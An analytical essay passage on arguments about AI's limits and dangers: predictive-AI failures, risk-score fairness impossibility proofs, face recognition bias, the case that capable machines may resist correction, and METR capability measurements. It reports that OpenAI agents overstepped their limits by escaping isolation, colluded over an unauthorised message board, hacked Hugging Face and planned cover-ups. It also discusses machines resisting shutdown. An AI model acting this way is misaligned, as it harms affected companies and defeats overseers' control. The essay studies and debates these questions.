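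Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the argument more selective in their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024). They define AI snake oil as AI that "does not and cannot work as advertised", and they find it mostly in predictive AI, which forecasts what will happen to particular people. They much more readily accept that generative AI, which produces text and images, is useful and improving, though its sellers exaggerate too.

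They give several reasons for their pessimism about prediction. One reason is that acting on an accurate forecast may do harm. A model trained on hospital records learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die, which was true because hospitals had given those patients intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma. Another reason is that people's lives depend on chance events that no records contain. In one scientific contest, 160 teams received thousands of facts about each of some 4,000 families and tried to predict how the children would be doing at 15. The best entries did only slightly better than a simple formula with four variables.

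Unlike Dreyfus, Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the limit to the unpredictability of the future rather than to the computer. A larger program would face the same accidents, and so would a human expert. The point about human experts leaves their argument most open to attack, because a poor forecast may still be better than the one it replaces. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), estimated from New York bail records that an algorithm could have cut crime by defendants awaiting trial by up to 25 per cent without jailing more people, or jailed up to 42 per cent fewer people without increasing crime. These estimates rely on past data, and a real court might have used the algorithm differently from the simulation. Still, they show that poor predictions are not enough to condemn a program when judges predict badly as well.

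### A risk score in Florida

COMPAS is a program that courts in several American states use to estimate whether defendants will commit another crime. It scores them from 1 to 10, using criminal records and a long questionnaire that does not ask about race. In May 2016 Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS. They obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked which of them were charged with a new crime over the next two years.

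The score was correct about 61 per cent of the time, and roughly as often for black as for white defendants. But it more often overestimated the risk for black defendants and underestimated it for white defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 44.9 per cent of black defendants and 23.5 per cent of white defendants had received a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, 28.0 per cent of black defendants and 47.7 per cent of white defendants had received a low score.

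Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that ProPublica had looked at the wrong numbers. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, and that likelihood was nearly the same for both groups. Among defendants with medium or high scores, about 63 per cent of black defendants and about 59 per cent of white defendants reoffended. By that standard the program was fair, or even slightly lenient towards black defendants.

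Both sides' calculations were correct, so the argument about reliability cannot settle their dispute, although COMPAS could also be criticized as unreliable. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that people with no legal training, recruited online, predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS from a short description of each defendant. A formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions did about as well.

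### Why no score could satisfy both sides

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two standards conflict whenever one group reoffends more often than the other. Her proof needs four quantities for each group:

- *p* is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people flagged as high risk who do reoffend.
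- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the score fails to flag.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the score flags.

They are connected by one equation:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The equation can be derived by counting. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have different base rates, and a score has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in both.

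| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged (70 per cent of them) | 350 | 210 |
| Everyone flagged (reoffenders are 60 per cent of them) | 583 | 350 |
| People flagged who do not reoffend | 233 | 140 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 233/500 ≈ 0.47 | 140/700 = 0.20 |

People who do not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be labelled high-risk if they belong to the first group, even though people with that label reoffend at the same rate in both groups and the score misses the same share of reoffenders in each. In Broward County, about 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. Using these rates and the county's other figures, the equation reproduces ProPublica's false positive rates.

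Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They require that a score mean what it says, so that 30 per cent of the people with a score of 0.3 do reoffend. In any group, the scores then add up to the number of reoffenders. Let *x* be the average score of people who do not reoffend and *y* the average score of those who do. Dividing by the size of the group gives

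(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*.

They also require *x* and *y* to be the same for both groups, so that neither the harmless nor the dangerous members of one group get higher scores than their counterparts in the other. With a base rate of 0.5, the equation reduces to *x* = 1 − *y*. With a base rate of 0.3, it becomes 0.7*x* = 0.3(1 − *y*). Both equations can hold only if *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, meaning the score predicts everybody perfectly.

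This is an impossibility argument inside a harm argument, and it concerns a limit in principle. The limit applies to human judges as well as computers, since the equation holds for any way of sorting people into two groups, so it gives no reason to prefer a judge to a program. It does rule out the defence that a score is fair without qualification because it passes one test.

More accurate prediction helps, up to a point. If the PPV rises to 0.9 and the FNR falls to 0.1, the false positive rates in the example fall to 0.10 and 0.043. Far fewer harmless people get the label, and the gap shrinks from 27 percentage points to about 6. But the first rate is still seven-thirds of the second. As long as both groups have the same PPV and FNR, that ratio depends only on their base rates, so greater accuracy doesn't change it unless it eliminates false positives entirely. If Narayanan and Kapoor are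 right about accidents, no risk score will come close to eliminating them.

A court could equalise the false positive rates by requiring a higher score before it flags members of the group with the higher base rate. Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues examined this option with the Broward County data in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017). They found that equal error rates required different thresholds for different races. The rule that best protected public safety used one threshold for everybody but produced large racial disparities. Many people would consider either rule unjust.

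The base rates are also open to question, because courts record arrests and charges, and people commit crimes that the police never see. Kristian Lum and William Isaac showed in 2016 that a predictive policing program, run on drug arrests in Oakland, California, would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although surveys suggested that the two groups used drugs about equally. The program could have predicted future arrests very well, but greater accuracy would have meant repeating the pattern of past policing more closely.

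### Gender Shades

Face analysis is different, because a photograph usually does contain the answer. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that guessed whether a face was a man's or a woman's. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, which they sorted by sex and skin tone. Earlier test photographs were mostly of light-skinned people, so a company could report high accuracy without noticing whose faces its program got wrong.

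The programs misclassified at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. For darker-skinned women the error rates were 20.8 per cent for Microsoft, 34.5 per cent for Face++ and 34.7 per cent for IBM.

Microsoft responded that it was already working on the problem. IBM announced a new version and published its own test, in which the error rate for darker-skinned women was about 3.5 per cent. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the audit later in 2018, they found that the rate had fallen to 1.5 per cent for Microsoft and 4.1 per cent for Face++, but only to 17 per cent for IBM. They also tested Amazon's program, which the first audit had left out, and found that it misidentified the sex of 31 per cent of darker-skinned women. Amazon objected that the test had used an old version, and that its police customers used the program to match faces to identities, which is a different task from guessing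 a person's sex.

Amazon was right that the tasks differ, but the second audit still shows that much of the disparity came from neglect, because the companies that Buolamwini and Gebru had publicly named reduced it within about a year. No mathematical constraint like Chouldechova's equation prevented this, since a classifier that makes almost no errors can work almost equally well for everyone. The improvement did not address the objection that machines should not assign a sex to strangers at all. Microsoft removed sex classification from its face service in 2022.

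### Which harms shrink as systems improve

In December 2025, seven years after *Gender Shades*, the British Home Office published tests of the face recognition program that police forces use to search custody photographs. At one setting, the program wrongly suggested a match in 0.04 per cent of searches for white people, 5.5 per cent for black people and 9.9 per cent for black women. The Home Office said it had bought a new program that showed no significant bias in tests. If the new program performs as well in police use, a better product will have removed most of this harm.

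The police could have reduced the harm without a new program by using a stricter setting. The *Guardian* reported that police chiefs had ordered one to limit the bias, then withdrew the order because the share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56 to 14 per cent. The forces wanted leads, and the false ones harmed other people. An accurate program reduces the trade-off between finding leads and avoiding false matches, but someone still has to choose the setting.

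In October 2025, a camera system at a school in Baltimore County, Maryland, mistook a teenager's crisp packet for a gun. Security staff looked at the image and cancelled the alert, but the principal had not seen the cancellation and reported the alert, and armed police handcuffed the boy. Omnilert, which makes the system, said the process had "functioned as intended". A better detector or a phone call would have prevented this. The case is the simplest form of the three-premise argument, and engineers can answer it.

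Software that claims to detect AI-written text may become less reliable as language models learn to write more like people, because the difference it looks for gets smaller. Teachers use such software to accuse students of cheating. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission accused the company Workado of advertising its detector as 98 per cent accurate when independent testing had put the figure at 53 per cent, barely better than chance.

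Hiring software raises the same problem as the Oakland program. Derek Mobley claims that Workday's screening tools discriminate by age, and in May 2025 a federal judge in California let him pursue the claim on behalf of other applicants over 40. Workday denies this and says that employers make the decisions. The court has not found that the tools discriminate. But if a program learns from the past choices of an employer that passed over older applicants, predicting those choices more accurately will not help older applicants.

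Critics have continued to demand proof that products work. In *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, Bender and Muldowney (2026) ask journalists for evidence that their AI tools "function as advertised". They advise people to judge each technology separately, and they defend the software that turns scanned pages into text as useful for research and long familiar to reporters. Parnas had earlier used the same technology as an example of an unsolved problem in his column *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, where he complained about how often his own software misread a page. Judgments about whether a technology works should therefore include a date. Bender and Muldowney are also suspicious of scientific results credited to AI. For mathematics, their question was answered within months by that autumn's computer-checked proofs. Those proofs are not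 evidence that newsroom tools work, however, so it is still fair for a newspaper to ask its supplier for such evidence.

In the same column Parnas warned about programs that "almost always work", because people come to depend on them and stop looking for mistakes. Suppose a program errs in one case out of 10, and a clerk who checks every case catches 99 errors out of 100. One error gets through in every 1,000 cases. The office then adopts a better program, which errs in one case out of 500, and dismisses the clerk, leaving the people hurt by errors with nobody to complain to. Two errors now get through in every 1,000 cases.

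Since 2025, American immigration officers have used a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people by their faces. Congressman Bennie Thompson said officials had told him that an officer could treat a match as definitive, even if a birth certificate showed that the person was a citizen. In January 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that the app had given two different names for the same woman. Greater accuracy would protect people like her from a false match, but it would also let officers identify almost anyone they pointed a phone at.

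## The argument that capable machines are dangerous

An officer with a perfect face recognition app could do a great deal of harm, but the officer would be the one doing it. Since the 1940s some critics have feared that machines more capable than people might do harm that nobody intended and nobody could stop. Their argument has four premises:

1. Machines can come to exceed human ability in nearly every kind of thinking.
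2. Greater ability does not by itself bring good aims.
3. A capable system with the wrong aims will resist correction.
4. People will build such systems before they know how to give them good aims or keep them correctable.

If all four premises are true, people will probably lose control of machines cleverer than themselves, and some who accept the argument expect everyone to die. The conclusion depends on every premise, so someone who thought each one 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it, would put the chance that all four are true at 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. A person can therefore find every step plausible and still doubt the conclusion, though 41 per cent is a frightening probability when the outcome might be human extinction.

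### From Wiener to Yudkowsky and Soares

In 1949 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that every degree of independence people gave to a learning machine was "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes" (reprinted in Vice). In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued against the reassuring idea that a machine can do only what its makers put into it. Arthur Samuel's checkers program had already learned to beat its creator.

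Wiener then imagined a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country really wants, the machine may win on points and destroy the country. He compared this with the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who makes a broom fetch water and nearly drowns. In *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, a contributor to the forum LessWrong noticed how closely these passages match the forum's own discussions of AI risk. But Wiener's machine can cause harm without resisting correction, because it acts faster than the people in charge, who may notice the mistake only after it has finished.

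I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, added the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is such an activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good was then more hopeful than the people who now quote him. He thought human survival depended on building the machine soon, but in a 1998 note he suggested replacing "survival" with "extinction" in that claim.

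Good's forecasts were inaccurate. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, found that in 1959 Good expected a useful artificial brain in about 20 years, with a range of 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he expected the intelligence explosion in 1978, and in 1970 he expected the ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years. This record is a reason to distrust forecasts of when the explosion will come, but it doesn't undermine his argument about machines that design machines, which includes no date.

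Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had long assumed that computer chips would stop improving around 2010. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay for *Wired* in 2000, he wrote that advances in molecular electronics had changed his mind, and that by 2030 machines might be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of the day. He worried equally about robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines, all of which might copy themselves and so spread a single mistake. Competing companies were doing most of the work, and he proposed that scientists give up the most dangerous research.

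The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the reasoning for the middle two premises in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about making paperclips. He also argued that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to stay switched on and acquire resources, since it will make fewer paperclips if somebody turns it off. Such a machine has a reason to behave well until people can no longer stop it. Good behaviour in tests would then be poor evidence of good aims, which makes the argument hard to refute by testing.

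Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, blamed the danger on the usual way of designing AI. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he wrote that engineers give a machine a fixed objective, and that any objective they can write down will leave out something people care about. A robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it's switched off. Russell proposed making the machine uncertain about what people want.

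He and three colleagues had worked out a simple case in 2017. A robot is considering an action whose value to its owner, *u*, it does not know. It can act, switch itself off, or wait for the owner, who will allow the action if *u* is positive and otherwise switch the robot off. Switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth the expected value of max(*u*, 0), which is never less than the value of acting or switching off. Suppose *u* is 10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, while waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, so the robot does best to leave the owner able to switch it off. If the robot is certain that *u* is 10, acting and waiting are both worth 10, and it has nothing to gain from the switch. If the owner often misjudges the action, the robot may do better to ignore the owner.

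Intelligent machines therefore don't necessarily resist correction. But developers don't build language models the way Russell recommended. They train a model until its behaviour looks right, without programming in an objective or a measure of uncertainty about one.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who run a small research institute in Berkeley, argued mainly that training rewards behaviour and that the aims it produces are likely to diverge from the trainers' intentions once the machine has new options. They compared training to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar was nourishing, after which people invented sweeteners with no nourishment. Bostrom had shown at most that bad aims are possible, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares argued that they are likely. The comparison with evolution is imperfect because developers can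 inspect and retrain a model, while evolution has no foresight. Yudkowsky and Soares answered that developers would get no second attempt after a superintelligence's first serious failure. They called for an international halt.

### Doubt about the machine as an answer to the warning

Impossibility critics deny the first premise, which is why Landgrebe and Smith could tell their readers not to fear AI. Critics could now answer researchers who feared AI with the same doubts they had once raised about researchers' boasts. People who feared AI, meanwhile, ended up defending the industry's claims about what its products would soon be able to do.

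Web developer Maciej Cegłowski's talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016) lists Bostrom's premises, starting with the existence of thinking minds. Cegłowski compared the fear of a runaway machine with a question the Los Alamos physicists faced in 1945, whether an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. They could calculate a margin of safety because the laws of nuclear reactions were simple and well understood. Nobody has comparable laws for intelligence, which is a reason to distrust confident predictions of disaster and confident reassurance equally.

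Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known reassurance in 2015, when he said that he didn't work on keeping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. This is a "not soon" claim, and Ng allowed that killer robots might exist in the far future. Russell replied that the human race was in effect planning to move to Mars without asking what it would breathe there. Ng's comparison assumes the point in dispute, that people will see the problem coming early enough to solve it.

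In "Why AI Is Harder Than We Think" (2021), Melanie Mitchell named four mistakes that make researchers overconfident. Researchers treat success on a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence, and they assume that what is easy for people will be easy for machines. They describe programs with words like "understand", which overstate what the programs do. They also suppose that intelligence is all in the brain, when it may depend on the body. Most of this supports only the claim that progress will be slower than people expect.

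Her discussion of the last mistake also attacks Bostrom's separation of intelligence from goals. She wrote that nothing in psychology or neuroscience suggests that pure rationality can exist apart from the emotions and culture that shape people's aims. If she is right, a machine intelligent enough to take over the world would not have making paperclips as its only goal. But people have both emotions and culture, and some very intelligent people have pursued aims that horrified others. In August 2026, Mitchell was still arguing in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* that AI does not think or reason as humans do, but that could well be true of a dangerous machine.

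### The changes of mind of 2023

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work underlies modern neural networks, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely. He told the *New York Times* that he no longer thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. One reason was that a language model with about a trillion connections seemed to contain far more knowledge than a person, whose brain has around 100 trillion, so its way of learning might be better than the brain's. Another was that thousands of copies of a digital model can learn different things and share them immediately by exchanging weights, whereas people can only talk to each other.

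That July, Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, told a US Senate committee that he had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away. He now thought it might take a few years or a couple of decades, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 had mastered language much sooner than he expected. He later wrote that he had probably avoided the subject earlier because it is hard to accept that one's life's work may be harmful.

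Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, took part in a 2022 email debate and was among those more struck by GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities, according to *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* (2022). A year later he said in an interview that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He had thought human-level machines were centuries away, and he had not believed that a network passing signals in one direction could do what language models did. He now feared that AI would become as incomprehensible to people as people are to cockroaches.

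All three had changed their view of the first premise and then begun to worry about the others. Hinton and Bengio later signed one of the open letters of 2023. Their reversal is good evidence that the new systems surprised experts. It is weaker evidence that machines will resist correction, because GPT-4 had not done so and LeCun, who knew the technology equally well, did not join them.

### Normal technology

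By 2025, critics who disputed the danger could no longer easily argue that the machines were weak. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor, whose book *AI Snake Oil* had attacked predictive AI, accepted that AI might matter as much as electricity did, but pointed out that factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors. They also distinguished a system's capability from its power, which depends on the access people give it. In dangerous fields, regulation, legal liability and the need for proven reliability delay that access. They recommended limited permissions, monitoring and other defences that work even if the system's aims are bad.

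Progress in AI weakens this reply much less than it weakens Ng's, because a more capable model does not by itself get a hospital to hand over its records. The reply's one weak point is that it assumes people have to grant access, when an AI system good at breaking into computers can get it without permission.

### Pinker and Alexander

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker doubts nearly every step of this argument. In a comment reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he accused those who fear extinction of laying out a chain of abstract reasoning with "one dubious assumption after another". In September 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), Pinker declined, saying that such debates are a spectator sport, but he stood by his view that most of the doom scenarios,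 starting with the paperclip machine, are "preposterous".

Pinker's first objection was to the idea that intelligence is a quantity of power that rises from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. He held that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) answered on 6 October that he needed only an everyday comparison of intelligence. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that the series will at some point surpass humans. He agreed that progress must eventually level off, but saw no good argument that it would stop just below human level. He added that abilities tend to rise together in rats and primates as well as people, and that the models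 best at translation also write the best sonnets.

He also went through Pinker's record. In the 2022 debate, Gary Marcus had noticed that GPT-3 could not say how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and adds another. Alexander expected later models to get such questions right, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 could answer the trophy question. In 2023 Pinker again doubted that progress would be exponential.

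Alexander was the better forecaster. Pinker's remark about experiments still has some merit, because even a highly intelligent machine testing a drug must wait to see whether the patients recover. This limits how fast intelligence turns into power, except in fields such as mathematics and software, where a computer can check its own results. Even if GPT-9 is more intelligent than any human being, its intelligence would not determine its aims.

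In November, Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) addressed Alexander's own forecasts. Alexander had co-written AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025. In one of its endings, a superintelligent system appears safe, brings years of progress, and then kills almost everyone in 2030. Pinker noted that Alexander and his co-authors had named 2027 as the most likely year and that 2027 was six weeks away, but he conceded that their median dates were later. Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Robbins (2026) quotes Pinker's description of such figures as "moods with decimal points" in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire of the exchange.

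Many researchers share this worry. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The survey measures how common the worry is, not how large the danger is, because nobody can check such estimates against past cases. Robbins points out that the two men agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it without banning it.

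### Proofs that nobody could control a superintelligence

Some people who accept the first premise have an impossibility argument of their own, which is that nobody could ever control a superintelligence. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues gave it a mathematical form in "Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" (2021). They built it on Turing's result about whether programs stop:

1. Suppose there were a checker that could examine any program with its input and always say correctly whether running it would harm people.
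2. Take any program *T* and input *I*. Write a new program that simulates *T* running on *I* and, if the simulation ever stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people exactly when *T* stops on *I*.
4. The checker would therefore reveal whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible.
5. So no such checker can exist.

The proof is valid, but it rules out only a checker that is right about every possible program. Some programs are easy to verify as harmless, such as one that prints "hello" and stops. A checker could answer "safe", "unsafe" or "don't know", and its owners could run only the programs it labels safe. They would reject some harmless programs, but this arrangement is consistent with Turing's theorem. The proof by van Rooij and colleagues has a similar gap, since it too relies on the hardest cases.

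The argument also doesn't depend on the program being intelligent. The program in step 2 could be a word processor, so the same reasoning would show that nobody can contain one. In the 1980s the computer scientist Fred Cohen proved that no program can detect every computer virus without error, but companies have sold useful antivirus software ever since.

A defender of Alfonseca's conclusion could say that the modest checker would return "don't know" for every useful AI system. That is roughly true today. Nobody can prove much about how a network with billions of weights will behave in the open world, and nobody has a formal definition of harm, the same difficulty Parnas had with missile defence. These are limits of current methods, which better methods might overcome. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody is close to achieving control, not that it is impossible. Their claim is more modest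 than an impossibility claim, but more worrying because it concerns the machines that companies are building.

The mistake mirrors Landgrebe and Smith's, with the lack of a universal test in place of the lack of a guarantee.

### How long a task an AI system can do

The most widely quoted evidence for the first premise comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. It gives software tasks to AI agents, which are models that work through a job in many steps by using a computer, and compares them with skilled people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the agent should complete half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve of roughly this form:

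P(success) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and β is 1, the agent succeeds on 80 per cent of half-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks.

GPT-5, which METR added to its results in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's original chart showed the horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for AI research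 were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent works alone for two hours, or that it can do everything a person does in that time. METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and computer security, with clear instructions and usually an automatic test of success. The human times are for people new to the project, who are slower than experienced employees. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

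In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He acknowledged that some internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone and that Anthropic, which had released less data, may be ahead. Neither seems likely to explain the whole gap. Models are also weak at judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

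This pattern fits Pinker's description of intelligence as a set of mechanisms that are good at some problems and bad at others, while the trend fits Alexander's forecasts. Models are already superhuman at some kinds of work, and that autumn's mathematical results make it hard to believe in a general barrier at the human level, but no machine yet exceeds people at nearly everything.

Good's explosion also requires AI to speed up AI development. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had access to the company's internal data. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the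 difference. This doubling is not in itself an explosion, which needs each gain in speed to produce another at least as large. If each gain produced one half as large, the gains would add up to only twice the first (1 + ½ + ¼ + …). Mowshowitz reads the assessment as showing no bottleneck that would prevent an explosion, but outsiders cannot easily judge this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

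Whether AI progress is ahead of or behind the AI 2027 scenario depends on the measure used. Mowshowitz puts the speed-up in research several months ahead of the scenario's timetable, while Naam calculates that the scenario's task lengths were more than 110 times those that OpenAI and Google found in their own work.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped the company's control during a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, describe how the agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the hack, which lasted several days.

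OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), roughly 700 of them found a way to communicate and pursued goals that none could have achieved alone. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, puts the swarm at about 1,200 and reports that the agents also planned how to cover up their actions. The agents left behind tens of thousands of messages.

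The incident supports the premise that ability does not bring good aims. The agents were skilled enough to cooperate on a difficult task but did not respect the limits their makers had set. The incident also gives some support to the premise about resisting correction, because the agents tried to hide what they were doing, and people cannot correct what they do not know about. It does not show that the agents would have fought a shutdown, or that they had any lasting aim beyond the test. Futrelle saw no superhuman intelligence in their behaviour, but Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", and warned that later swarms might hide their tracks better.

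Gebru and Bender (2026), in *「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな*, the Japanese edition of an essay against AI companies' hype, called the summer's hacking incidents security failures. They objected that talk of a "runaway model" shifts blame from the company to its product. They are right about responsibility, because whoever runs such agents has to contain them. But weak security matters most when the system it contains is able to get out and likely to try. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, made a similar case after an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare portal. He argued that the real danger is mundane and that the companies' fixation on a coming machine god makes it worse. Stronger isolation and closer monitoring would help on either view, and Narayanan and Kapoor had recommended both. The breach does weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's assumption that people decide how much access a system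 has.

The summer's events are most relevant to the premise that companies will build such systems before they can control them, since three leading developers were running agents they could not reliably contain. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic and Meta reported that their own agents had broken into other companies, four in Anthropic's case and one in Meta's. In September OpenAI acknowledged further incidents, including one at RubyGems, a widely used store of code. OpenAI described its agents' actions there as "benign", while the researchers who discovered them reported some 2,000 malicious packages and attempts to steal credentials.

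However, humanity survived all of these failures, which counts against the most pessimistic version of the argument. Developers can study what the agents did and build better barriers, as engineers do after other accidents. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that lessons from agents that leave their plans on a message board may not carry over to a system clever enough to hide its plans.

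## The "stochastic parrots" paper and its two kinds of claim

Gebru and Bender, who called the hacking incidents of 2026 security failures, had earlier written the best-known critical paper on language models with colleagues, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). The paper makes a claim about what language models lack and gives a list of harms. Most of the later argument has been about the claim, although most of the harms do not depend on it.

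### The octopus on the cable

The claim comes from an earlier paper, *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), in which Bender and Koller (2020) objected to colleagues who wrote that language models "understand" text. They called the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, its form. They defined meaning as a relation *M* ⊆ *E* × *I*, a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) in which *e* is an expression and *i* is something a person can use *e* to communicate. To understand *e* is to work out *i*. A language model is trained only on expressions, so in their view it has nothing from which to learn *i*.

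Bender and Koller illustrated this with two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages by telegraph. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for comments, the octopus has no idea what a coconut is and replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that. Then a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. They thought the octopus would fail at this point.

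Searle had assumed that his Chinese Room gave perfect answers. Bender and Koller held that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test", so their claim is partly a prediction. They tried GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, in the octopus's role, and one of its replies advised punching the bear with a stick and running to the store. The model completed "Three plus five equals" with seven, six and ten, among other things. They wrote that such sums were beyond "any pure LM", meaning any system trained only to predict text. According to *To Dissect an Octopus* (Michael, 2020), an essay on the debate, GPT-3 got the arithmetic right that year, and it was also a pure language model.

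Michael also thought the test was unfair to GPT-2. The octopus practises imitating B and is then tested on imitating B, whereas GPT-2 was trained to continue web pages, which are often neither true nor helpful. Writers mention black sheep disproportionately often because white ones are not worth mentioning. A model that predicts text well may therefore produce falsehoods even if it has learned the facts.

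Bender and Koller considered whether enough text might make up for the missing half of the pairs. They answered that people always have new things to say, so the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many messages and replies. But a system that generalises doesn't need to memorise replies, just as a child can add without memorising every sum.

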